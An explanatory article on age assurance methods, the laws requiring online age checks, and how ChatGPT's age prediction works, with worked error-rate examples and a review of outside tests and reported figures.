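# ChatGPT's age prediction and the laws that require age checks online

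## Methods of checking age online, and what laws ask of them

Age assurance is any method by which an online service finds out a user's age or age band. Methods range from simple ones, such as typing in a birth date, to demanding ones, such as scanning a passport. The method OpenAI began using for its chatbot ChatGPT in January 2026 falls between these. Its software estimates from an account's behaviour whether the owner is under 18, and accounts that seem to belong to minors get a more restricted version of ChatGPT. At the same time, the United Kingdom, Australia, a number of US states and the European Union were bringing in rules that require online services to check ages, each with its own legal test, so an estimate that satisfies one test can fail another.

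### Four methods

Self-declaration means that the user states an age or birth date and nothing checks it. A brewery's website uses this method when it asks visitors for their year of birth before showing them the beers. It takes a few seconds and gives the service an age before first use, but it stops only children who answer honestly. Systematic checks have nevertheless been rare. BSI, the British standards body, cites OECD research in which only two of 50 online services aimed at children systematically established age when someone opened an account.

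Age verification establishes age from a reliable record, such as an identity document or data held by a bank or mobile operator. Someone who joins an online betting site may have to photograph their driving licence and then their face, so that software can match the two. The user must have the document and be willing to share it, but the check gives a result within minutes, before they first use the service. The record must be evidence of the user's age. *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, accepts a check through the user's bank but rejects payment by debit card, because people under 18 can hold one. Verification does not have to reveal the user's identity, since a bank can confirm that a customer is an adult without passing on anything else.

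Age estimation judges a person's age from a physical trait, usually the face in a photograph, much as a shop assistant judges by eye whether a customer is old enough to buy wine. Online, the check takes place before the user first uses the service. The user needs a camera but no identity documents, and software returns an age or "over 18" within seconds. The result is always approximate, because a person's face doesn't visibly change on the day they turn 18.

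Age inference uses behaviour and account data. OpenAI calls its version "age prediction". The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E Age Inference* (2025), the report of an Australian trial, describes three steps: find a fact about a person, confirm that it belongs to the user, and draw a reasonable conclusion about age. For example, if a person's name and address match an entry on the Australian electoral roll, that person is probably over 18, since nobody younger may vote. A pupil in Year 9 is probably between 13 and 15. Slang typical of preteens suggests a user under 12, though the report rates that conclusion as low confidence.

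The main attraction of age inference is that users don't have to provide any new information. Most of the real-time systems in the Australian trial returned a result in under five seconds, but they could use existing information, such as an email address or past purchases. A service that relies on what people do in their own accounts has to wait for that activity, and on the first day it has little more than a stated birth date. It is also hard to confirm that the information belongs to the right person, since a mother and son who share a login will have their activity mixed together.

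The trial's main finding was that inference is "viable and effective in a variety of use cases". This calls for some caution, because the assessors relied on the providers' practice statements and privacy policies, interviews and public material, and considered accuracy "as claimed". They added that inference does not always suit high-stakes uses. They also worried about privacy where inference runs across a whole platform. Checking one session and discarding the data is a modest intrusion, but continuous monitoring of an account can produce a profile of its owner.

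The line between estimation and inference is blurred in practice. The Australian Government's *Social Media Minimum Age Fact sheet* (2026) lists language among the things that age *estimation* analyses, whereas the Age Assurance Technology Trial's report treats slang as material for *inference*. Yet the trial also describes estimation as the analysis of "physical or behavioural characteristics". A correction to *Part A* of its report says that the "age estimation" technology of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, considers behavioural information and not, as first printed, biometric information. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* has no separate word for inference and uses "age assurance" for verification and estimation together. So when a statute permits "age estimation", a company that analyses behaviour has to read the statute's definition to know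 whether its method qualifies.

### The two errors

All these methods make two kinds of mistake. They can treat a person under the age limit as an adult (a missed minor) or treat an adult as a minor (a wrongly restricted adult). The usual statistical terms, false positive and false negative, are ambiguous here because some writers count a detected minor as the positive result and others count a confirmed adult.

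Making an age check stricter catches more minors but also affects more adults. Many British shops, for example, ask for identification from anyone buying alcohol who looks under 25, although the legal age is 18. This inconveniences many customers in their early twenties but reduces sales to 17-year-olds. Age inference software gives each account a score, and the company makes the same choice when it decides how high the score must be before restrictions start.

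A hypothetical service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are under 18. At first it restricts only accounts with very high scores, which include 60 of the minors and 18 of the 900 adults. The company then lowers the score needed for restriction, and the service restricts 90 minors and 135 adults. Adults now make up more than half of the 225 restricted accounts, even though the software judged 85% of all adults correctly, because the service has many more adults than minors.

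The software was the same at both settings. A 17-year-old and a 19-year-old who both ask for help with chemistry late in the evening look much the same, so the company will misclassify some people wherever it sets the threshold. Moving the threshold so that fewer adults are treated as minors means more minors are treated as adults, and vice versa, while better evidence can reduce both errors.

A second check can ease this trade-off. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, recommends a layered or "waterfall" approach in *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry*, partly to manage errors in inference and estimation, and partly so that platforms need not verify every user. In the invented service, the 135 adults could send a selfie or an identity document to have the restrictions lifted. The second check would not catch the 10 missed minors, because the service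 already treats them as adults and would not require it.

In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said that when it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information, it would default to the under-18 experience and let adults prove their age. This may not always happen in practice. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, describes test accounts registered to adults that never switched to the teen version over many days, even after the testers said they were 13.

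### Four questions to put to a law

An engineer might hope for a technical standard that settles which method is good enough. The international one, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), declines to do so. It defines terms and describes what an age assurance system should be like, but it leaves both the choice of method and the age line to policy makers. The answers therefore have to come from each law, and four questions bring them out:

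1. Does the law cover this kind of service?
2. Which age line does it draw?
3. What must follow when a user is a minor?
4. How good must the check be?

It is easy to overlook whether a law covers a service, but if it doesn't, its age-check rules don't apply. Legislators wrote many of these rules with social networks or pornography sites in mind, and a chatbot is neither. Australia's minimum age for social media, for example, excludes messaging, online gaming and services that exist mainly for education or health support. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the UK's Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that meets all three of these conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. A company could therefore bring its chatbot under the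 Act by adding web search, without having considered children.

The age line is usually 13, 16 or 18, and a system built for one line does not necessarily work for another. Suppose a country bars under-16s from a certain kind of app, and one such app sorts users only into over and under 18. To comply, the company can either shut out everyone classed as under 18, including the 16- and 17-year-olds whom the law allows in, or find another way to identify users under 16.

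A company that identifies a user as a minor may exclude them, give them a restricted version of the service, or require a parent's consent. The harm from a mistake depends on which of these it does. An adult wrongly given a restricted chatbot loses some features until he sends in a selfie, while an adult wrongly excluded from a social network loses his account and perhaps years of photographs. If parental consent is required, the company must also check that the person giving it is an adult and the child's parent.

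### How good the check must be

This last question is where laws differ most, and they fall roughly into four types.

Some laws name the acceptable methods. For example, a state statute might require a website to check "a government identity document or a bank record" before it shows sexual material. Behavioural inference would not satisfy this law, however accurate it was, because it is not on the list. Such a rule gives companies certainty, but it can reject a good new method while accepting a document check that a teenager can pass with his brother's licence.

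Other laws set a performance standard. A country might require that a check miss no more than five of every 100 minors in tests by an independent laboratory. Any method can pass in principle, but the company needs a measurement of the share of minors its check misses. A figure of "95% accuracy" across all users would not help, since the standard covers only minors. The invented service above would fail at both of its settings, because it misses 40 of every 100 minors at the first and 10 at the second. It could lower its threshold further to miss fewer minors, but it would then restrict still more adults.

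Laws seldom set purely numerical standards for age checks. Under the UK Act, certain services must use "highly effective" age assurance, which Ofcom judges by technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Ofcom also lists methods it considers capable or incapable of meeting this standard, so the UK test relies partly on named methods. Ofcom groups checks differently from the four methods in this section. According to *Age assurance Ofcom publishes report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom calls a declared age followed by analysis of the user's activity "passive", and a check such as a face scan or photo ID "active".

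A third type of law requires reasonable effort. If a video app must "make reasonable efforts" to keep out under-16s, one 15-year-old with an account proves very little against the company. A regulator would want to know whether the app looked for underage accounts, what it did when a teacher reported one, and whether the same child could sign up again the next day with a new email address. Australia's social media law is of this type. It requires "reasonable steps", and companies that don't take them face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Inference can serve as one of several measures under such a law, but a company that used nothing else would find it harder to show that it had complied.

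Finally, some laws apply only once the company knows a user's age. For example, a law might require a games company that knows a player is under 13 to get a parent's permission before it keeps the child's data. A company that has never asked anyone's age may have no such duty until, say, a father writes to customer support about his ten-year-old's account. Lawyers call this condition actual knowledge, and it can make a company that avoids finding out users' ages legally safer than one that tries. Inference makes the condition harder to apply, because it is not obvious whether a company "knows" that a user is a child when its software rates the account 90% likely to belong to one. Users may also tell a chatbot their age. If a tester says that she is 13 and the chatbot acknowledges it, somebody has to decide whether that exchange counts as knowledge on the company's part.

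### Why chatbots came into it

Eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, compared with about two thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in November. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Among the children who went online, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, though Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives that figure for ages 11 to 17 only. Of the children who used chatbots, more than a third did so every day, 53% used them for schoolwork, and 9% used them for company or to have someone to talk to.

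Many children in the United States also use chatbots. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, of whom 67% had used a chatbot. The share rose from 58% of those aged 9 to 12 to 77% of those aged 16 and 17. When asked which AI they used most, 40% of all the children named ChatGPT. Children aged 9 to 12 are below the minimum age of 13 for the teen accounts that OpenAI lets parents link to their own. Common Sense Media also points out that people can use ChatGPT without signing up. These users have no account history from which to infer an age.

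Among the children who used AI of any kind, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Conversations like these are central to the lawsuits over ChatGPT. *Three in ten U.S. teens use AI chatbots every day* reports that the families of at least two teenagers, Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey, have sued. Raine's parents filed their suit in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son's suicide, and Lacey's family filed theirs in November.

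OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction on 16 September 2025, between the two filings. The announcement doesn't mention a lawsuit, so the link to the lawsuits is inferred from its timing and the company's promises. OpenAI said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom where these conflicted, block graphic sexual content for users under 18, and alert parents with linked accounts if a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. It said it might also involve the police in rare emergencies. Litigation was probably not the only motive, because OpenAI also wanted to offer adults a less restricted ChatGPT and needed a way to tell which users were adults. The age prediction system was still a long-term project at the time, and OpenAI told families that parental controls would be the most reliable safeguard in the meantime.

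## How ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18

OpenAI switched on age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026, and said in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that the European Union would get it some weeks later. OpenAI uses the estimate to decide whether a user gets the adult or teen version of ChatGPT.

### One account, from sign-up to appeal

A 19-year-old student who opens an account and enters her real birth date probably starts in the adult version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has not said which version every new account starts in, but its help article *Age prediction in ChatGPT* covers accounts that move to the teen version after a period in the adult one. If she had given an age between 13 and 17, ChatGPT would have put her in the teen version without waiting for an estimate.

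As she uses ChatGPT, the software draws on signals from her account. In January OpenAI named four:

- how long the account has existed
- the times of day when the user is typically active
- usage patterns over time
- the age the user stated

The help article also lists the general topics that the user talks about. *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) likewise reports that OpenAI considers the types of queries people make. OpenAI may have added this signal after January, or it may only have begun to mention it then, since the phrase "usage patterns" is broad enough to have included topics from the start. Software can work out when the student is active from a log of times, but it has to process what she writes to identify her topics.

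None of these signals shows for certain whether a user is under 18. A long-standing account may still belong to a minor, because someone who joined at 13 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 could still be 17 today. An account that goes quiet during school hours may belong to a pupil or a teacher, and parents also ask homework questions.

Estimates can also change. Suppose the student spends several weeks reviewing school algebra for a resit, and a new estimate places her under 18. Her account stays active, but the teen protections start, and she receives an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify her age. The birth date she gave at sign-up doesn't prevent this, because OpenAI uses age prediction as an extra check on stated ages. Her settings show her age category, but she can't edit her birth date there.

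She can ignore the prompt and keep using the teen version. If she wants the adult version back, she verifies her age with Persona, an outside company that asks for a selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Once Persona confirms that she is 18 or older, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account. OpenAI then bases her age category on age verification or an estimate from her face, rather than on her behaviour.

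In January OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted adults would "always" have a fast, simple way to confirm their age. The current rules are less generous. Adults whom a new estimate has moved out of the adult version, like the student, can verify their age at any time. Whether anyone else can depends on the account, and OpenAI doesn't explain what makes an account eligible. In November 2026 its phone apps showed a "Verify age" option to people who could not use it. An adult who mistyped his birth year at sign-up, and so never had the adult version, seems to fall into this second group.

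Verification is also an awkward way to opt out of age prediction. OpenAI suggests that people who don't want their age predicted verify it instead, where that option is available. But the option doesn't appear in the settings menu for users OpenAI already classes as adults, who are the most likely to want to opt out on principle. They can try the verification web page or email OpenAI an objection.

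OpenAI also removes the teen protections from an account when it identifies the user as having turned 18. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the user and any linked parent get about a week's notice before the protections and the parental link end. OpenAI is introducing these automatic changes gradually. They can be triggered by a verified birth date or by ChatGPT "determining" that the user is an adult, but OpenAI does not say whether a changed age estimate is enough for ChatGPT to determine this.

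If the software mistakenly moves a 16-year-old to the adult version, he has to correct the mistake himself by selecting "I'm under 18" and verifying his age. His parents can urge him to do this but can't do it for him. A teenager who prefers the adult version has little reason to agree, and one whose account isn't linked to a parent's won't be asked.

### From signals to a yes or no

OpenAI has not published its model, so this paragraph describes how such software generally works. Developers train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on many accounts whose owners' ages they know. It learns which combinations of signals are more common among minors. It then gives each new account a score, which is often read as the probability that the owner is a minor, and the company puts accounts that score above its threshold into the teen version.

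A simple version of the calculation uses odds. Suppose that one user in ten is a minor, so the odds that a new account belongs to one are 1 to 9. The evidence then changes the odds as follows:

| Evidence | How common it is among minors compared with adults | Odds that the owner is a minor |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 9 |
| Adult birth date at sign-up | Half as common | 1 to 18 |
| No activity in school hours | Three times as common | 3 to 18 |
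| Mostly homework questions | Four times as common | 12 to 18 |

Odds of 12 to 18 mean a 40% chance that the owner is a minor. This user would get the adult version if the threshold were 50% and the teen version if it were 30%. All the numbers are invented. Multiplying them like this works only if the signals are independent, and these aren't, because the pupils who are in class all day are largely the same people who have homework in the evening. A good classifier learns to allow for such overlaps.

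The model can learn only from the examples it is given, however, and reliable ones are hard to find. Stated birth dates are plentiful, but many of the false ones come from children, the users it is most important to identify. Verified ages are more trustworthy, but they come from people with a reason to verify, many of them adults who say they were wrongly classed as under 18. OpenAI has not said whose ages it used. It says it continuously refines the model as it learns which signals improve accuracy, so an error rate measured in one month may be out of date a few months later.

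OpenAI's promise to err on the side of caution is in effect a promise about where it sets the threshold. In September 2025 it promised "the under-18 experience" in cases of doubt or incomplete information. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI might also ask for an identity document in some cases or countries, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could ask to see your ID*. By January OpenAI was promising "a safer experience" instead, without explaining whether this still meant the full teen version.

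Neither wording sets a threshold for doubt. A cautious company would give the teen version to the user in the table, who has a 40% chance of being a minor. The second row shows a new account with an adult birth date and no history, and its odds of 1 to 18 amount to a chance of just over 5%. A company that required 95% certainty that a user was an adult would therefore have to start every new customer in the teen version, and adults would complain. The Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts stayed in the adult version for days, which suggests that OpenAI does not apply such a strict standard.

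"Incomplete information" is just as open to interpretation. Its ordinary meaning covers every new account, and perhaps also the account of someone who asks ChatGPT two questions a month. If OpenAI means something narrower, such as a missing birth date, the default protects far fewer minors than it appears to.

### What changes for an account placed under 18

In January 2026 the teen version of ChatGPT consisted mainly of content restrictions meant to reduce users' exposure to sexual, romantic or violent role play, graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, risky viral challenges, and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. A month earlier, OpenAI had added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

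On 18 August 2026, OpenAI packaged the restrictions as a product called ChatGPT for Teens (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The company expected to finish the worldwide rollout within two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026). The product is available on free and paid personal plans.

Much of the new version concerns schoolwork. Study mode asks guiding questions where ordinary ChatGPT would give an answer. If a teenager seems to be using ChatGPT to avoid doing an assignment, a reminder steers them towards study mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set hours when it is on by default.

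ChatGPT also should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said it shouldn't call itself a friend either. Teenagers see more frequent reminders to take a break.

Parents can do more if they link their account to their child's, which both must agree to. They can set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and they receive alerts in certain high-risk situations. OpenAI added alerts about violent threats in July and about possible eating disorders in August. Jonas said that full-time employees review flagged material before OpenAI contacts a parent, and that the company aims to do so within an hour. Parents cannot read the conversations.

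OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists a few differences between teenagers' and adults' accounts that don't involve conversations. Adults on the two cheapest tiers, Free and Go, may see advertisements, while teenagers see none on any tier. Teenagers also have safe search on by default in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser.

OpenAI has a financial reason to avoid restricting adults by mistake, because it can't show ads to the adults it restricts on those two tiers. Lawsuits over harm to teenagers give it a reason to avoid treating teenagers as adults. It isn't known how OpenAI weighs the two when it sets its threshold.

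For the 19-year-old student, the teen version is mostly a nuisance. She gets homework reminders when she wants a quick answer, and she can't play one of the lovers in a love story she writes with ChatGPT. If she is on the free plan, she also stops seeing ads. Some adults in her position won't bother with a selfie, so the number of appeals probably understates how many adults are wrongly restricted.

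Placing a teenager in the teen version of ChatGPT protects them only as well as that version works. Common Sense Media tested it in October and found failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

### Adult mode

Among OpenAI's plans to give adults more freedom, "adult mode" depended most on age prediction. The press used that name for a version of ChatGPT that would write erotica.

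In October 2025, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults in December, as OpenAI rolled out "age-gating" more fully (heise online, *Adult Mode*). Money was one likely motive. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes a specialist who thought that OpenAI wasn't earning much from subscriptions and that erotica would bring "quick money".

OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December 2025. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that month that it would launch in the first quarter of 2026, and that the company wanted to improve its age prediction first. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026* describes the age prediction model as still in early testing then.

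In January 2026, the month age prediction launched, OpenAI briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight outside researchers and experts, on its plan for an erotic mode in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises the Wall Street Journal's later report on the briefing. The members unanimously objected, arguing that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company told the council that it intended to go ahead.

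Some OpenAI staff also worried about compulsive use and about users seeking ever more extreme material. The company was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of child abuse or non-consensual sex. It planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, audio or video.

The objection about minors directly challenged age prediction. In support of it, the Journal reported that the system had at one point treated about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

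At the start of March OpenAI postponed adult mode again, saying that other upgrades had higher priority (TechRadar, *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*). On 26 March it confirmed that the plan was on hold indefinitely. According to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), it wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before making a decision. Investors had reportedly doubted that the revenue would justify the damage to the company's reputation.

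Adult mode still had no launch date in early September, though OpenAI had not ruled it out, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column. ChatGPT still restricted requests for explicit sexual content from users of all ages.

The delay of adult mode makes mistaking a minor for an adult less serious than it might have been. A 15-year-old whom the software classifies as an adult currently gets ordinary ChatGPT, which lacks the teen version's extra protections but doesn't offer erotica. With adult mode, he might have had access to erotica too. How likely that was would have depended on what Altman meant by "verified". If every user of adult mode had to show Persona a document, an error in age prediction alone would not have let a minor in. The press calculation that millions of teenagers could have gained access assumes that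 being classified as an adult would have been enough.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not published its threshold or its error rates, or said whether it uses the same threshold in every country. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said how accurately age prediction performed in testing. Error rates for each year of age would be more informative than a single figure for all minors, such as the reported 12%. A 17-year-old is presumably harder to tell from an adult than a 13-year-old is, so the same average could describe a system that misses mainly 17-year-olds or one that also misses many younger children.

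How long the software takes to make a first estimate is also unknown. It could take an hour or a month, and it might depend on how much someone uses ChatGPT. Until then, a child who has entered a false birth date may have the adult version. If he opens a new account whenever the software classifies him as under 18, the wait starts again.

OpenAI describes age prediction only for accounts, and has not said whether logged-out visitors get the adult version, the teen version or something in between. A teenager could try to avoid the restrictions on their account by logging out.

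Finally, OpenAI's *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?* states that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, and that users aged 13 to 18 must have a parent's consent. OpenAI's descriptions of age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens don't mention any check for that consent. As OpenAI describes it, age prediction estimates only whether a user is under 18, not whether they are under 13. Unless OpenAI has a further step that it hasn't described, a ten-year-old who signs up as a 30-year-old and is correctly identified as under 18 will get ChatGPT for Teens.

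## Measuring how often the estimate is wrong

OpenAI acknowledges in its help article that age prediction "is not perfect". Without published error rates, outsiders have only one figure from a newspaper, one test by an advocacy group and scattered complaints from adults. How useful this evidence is depends on what a full set of error figures would include.

### Three error rates

The missed-minor rate is the share of all minors who are missed, and the wrongly-restricted-adult rate is the share of all adults who are wrongly restricted. A third figure, the share of restricted accounts that belong to adults, shows what proportion of people in the teen version have grounds to appeal.

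In a hypothetical group of 1,000 accounts, 100 belong to minors. The system misses 12% of the minors (a reported figure for ChatGPT) and restricts 5% of the adults (an invented figure). Twelve minors then get the adult version and 88 get the teen version. The teen version also goes to 45 of the 900 adults, who make up about a third of its 133 users.

That share depends on who uses the service as well as on the software's accuracy. If only 50 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, the same software would restrict about 48 adults and 44 minors, so adults would be the majority in the teen version.

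Companies often prefer to quote accuracy, the share of all accounts that the software sorts correctly. In the example it is 94.3%, because 943 of the 1,000 accounts end up in the right version. But a program that restricted nobody would score 90% while missing every minor. The next table shows how the same system's results change as the company moves its threshold.

| Share of adults restricted | Minors missed, of 100 | Adults restricted, of 900 | Adults' share of restricted accounts | Accuracy |
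|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 | 9 | 12% | 96.0% |
| 5% | 12 | 45 | 34% | 94.3% |
| 10% | 6 | 90 | 49% | 90.4% |
| 15% | 4 | 135 | 58% | 86.1% |

Every row except the second comes from a simple model in which minors' scores and adults' scores form two bell curves of equal width. A real system's numbers would differ, but reducing one kind of error would still increase the other.

A company that tuned its software for accuracy would choose the setting in the first row, which has the highest accuracy but misses nearly a third of the minors. As the system catches more minors, it restricts more adults for each additional one. Moving from the first row to the second catches 19 more minors and restricts 36 more adults, or about two adults per minor. Moving from the third to the fourth catches two more minors and restricts 45 more adults.

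### Why each year of age needs its own figure

Two systems can both miss 12 of 100 minors and still protect very different children. These figures are also invented:

| Age | Number of minors | Missed by system A | Missed by system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 14 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 15 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 25 | 2 | 3 |
| 17 | 30 | 9 | 4 |

System A misses almost a third of 17-year-olds but nobody under 15. System B misses roughly one in eight minors at every age. Most parents of a 13-year-old would choose system A.

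The overall rate also depends on whom the testers recruit. If they tested system A on equal numbers of each age, its missed-minor rate would fall from 12% to about 9%, because the sample would contain fewer 17-year-olds.

The same applies to adults. Suppose that 90 of the 900 adults are aged 18 to 20, and that 30 of the 45 wrongly restricted adults come from this group. Although the average error rate for adults is 5%, a third of the youngest adults then lose the adult version, compared with fewer than 2% of the rest. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) similarly notes that error rates for face scans would be higher in a narrow age range around a cutoff than its figures for the whole population.

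### How to test an age-inference system

A tester needs accounts whose owners' ages are known from a source other than the system. Appeals aren't enough because they reveal adults whom the software restricted by mistake, but a 15-year-old who has the adult version doesn't usually report it. A better method would be to recruit families who agree to share a child's birth date and let the tester see how ChatGPT classifies the child's real account.

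The sample has to be large. If 12 of 100 recruited minors were missed, the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 18%. With 1,000 minors, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. Measuring the rate that precisely for each age from 13 to 17 would take 5,000 minors.

The tester should also separate minors who gave their real age from those who gave an adult birth date, because ChatGPT puts the first group in the teen version without needing an estimate. If 60 of the 100 minors in the example gave their real age, all 12 missed minors would be among the other 40, and age prediction would have missed 30% of the minors it was needed to identify. Reporting only the 12% would make age prediction look more accurate than it is, because that figure includes the 60 minors who were placed correctly without it.

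Results should also include how long each account had existed when it was tested. A child might be in the adult version on day 1 and in the teen version on day 20, so an early test could count her as missed and a later one as caught. Reporting the missed-minor rate after one day, one week, two weeks and a month would show how long children go without the teen protections.

Finally, the tester should repeat the test. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children under 13 to three AI models. The models judged the children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their responses, depending on the model and the study. Every model sometimes placed the same recording both under 13 and over 18. One provider replaced its model with a successor that refused almost every question about age. Judging a voice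 is closer to age estimation than to inference, but an inference system can also change with an update. Stewart and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole pipeline, not just the model. For ChatGPT, that would include the stated birth date, the estimate, the switch to the teen version and the appeal.

### The 12% figure

The only error rate reported for ChatGPT's age prediction is the Wall Street Journal's March 2026 figure of about 12% of minors misclassified. Other outlets describe the timing differently. The Decoder says the error occurred "at times", Engadget says "at one point", and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* gives the rate as 12% "of the time". All three are retelling the Journal's report, so they add no independent evidence. Engadget's wording also means the rate may have changed since.

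None of these reports explains how OpenAI calculated the figure. It could come from a test set or from live accounts, and it may include teenagers who had given their real age. More importantly, the reports don't give a matching figure for adults mistaken for minors. A system that misses 12% of minors and restricts 1% of adults is much better than one that misses 12% of minors and restricts 20% of adults. OpenAI reportedly replied that its system performed to industry standards, but that doesn't show which of these two systems it resembles.

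The Journal also put the number of users under 18 at about 100 million a week. The system misses 12 million of them if the 12% rate applies to all minors. If the rate applies only to minors who gave an adult birth date, and there are, say, 40 million of them, the system misses just under 5 million.

The example of 1,000 accounts roughly matches ChatGPT's actual mix of users, about one in ten of whom is a minor. OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, so each account in the example stands for roughly a million people. If ChatGPT mistakenly restricted 5% of adults, that would be 45 million people. The true number could be far lower, and OpenAI could give a minimum by publishing how many restricted users later prove that they are adults.

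### Seven days as a 13-year-old

The most detailed outside test is in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Testers opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds (the exact number isn't given) and posed as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They talked about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing a parent to drive them places.

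None of the accounts moved to the teen version. The testers then told ChatGPT outright that they were 13 and in middle school, and its replies reflected this. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) quotes one reply: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." The accounts still remained in the adult version, and ChatGPT didn't ask for proof of age. Fowler works with the institute, so his article adds detail but is not independent confirmation.

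The software classifies accounts, so the sample size is the number of accounts, which is smaller than the thousand prompts used in the test. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a missed-minor rate of 12%. If the system caught 88% of minors and each account were an independent trial, the chance of it missing three in a row would be less than 2 in 1,000.

One explanation is that the accounts were all unusual in the same way. Adults were writing what they thought a 13-year-old would write, from accounts based in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some of the activity took place during school hours, when a real pupil would be less likely to be online. If one of these features made one account look adult, it would probably have made the others look adult too.

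Another explanation from OpenAI, reported in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026), is that a prediction can take up to two weeks, twice as long as the test lasted. The company also said that it deliberately relies on several signals and doesn't simply accept a user's stated age. This is partly reasonable, since a novelist may write as a 13-year-old and a father may paste in his daughter's question. But the testers supplied many signals besides the stated age, and it seems OpenAI should at least ask a child who repeatedly says she is 13 to verify her age.

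OpenAI says users get some added content protections during the waiting period, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The institute saw no extra safeguards appear after its testers gave their age. Both could be true, because protections that were on from the first day would not produce a visible change.

If the wait is two weeks, the seven-day test could not show whether the system eventually catches such accounts. A wait that long would also mean that a 13-year-old can spend up to two weeks without the full teen protections. Running the same test for a month, with a stated number of accounts and a comparison group of real 19-year-olds, would help distinguish slow detection from failed detection.

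The Youth AI Safety Institute campaigns for children's safety and gets its funding from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some of the products it evaluates. It says it has full editorial independence, and it let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors before publication. OpenAI disputes that the testing reflects how its safeguards work in practice, but Fried's article doesn't report OpenAI denying that the accounts stayed in the adult version.

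### Complaints from adults

The evidence about wrongly restricted adults is weaker still. In January 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in the teen version, some of them during the months of testing before the launch. Some objected mainly to having to verify their age, and one Reddit user threatened to cancel if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

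These complaints show that the error happens, but not how often. A thousand people posting complaints would be a tiny share of the adults on a service with a billion users, and many restricted adults may never notice or may not care enough to post. Complaints also underrepresent the opposite error, because minors mistaken for adults rarely complain. A company that set its threshold by the volume of complaints would therefore tend to miss more minors.

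### What research on inference has found

Australia's trial of age assurance gives no error rate for inference because, by its own account, its assessors did not check providers' accuracy claims. The assessors' judgments of the different signals are more useful. In the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025), the strongest signals were facts that legally require a minimum age, such as being on the electoral roll or having a credit card. The assessors were cautious about app preferences and general browsing, and providers mostly used account activity alongside other evidence or as an early screen. ChatGPT's signals, such as topics and times of use, are mostly of this weaker kind. The trial's favourable conclusion about inference therefore depends heavily on evidence that OpenAI hasn't said it uses.

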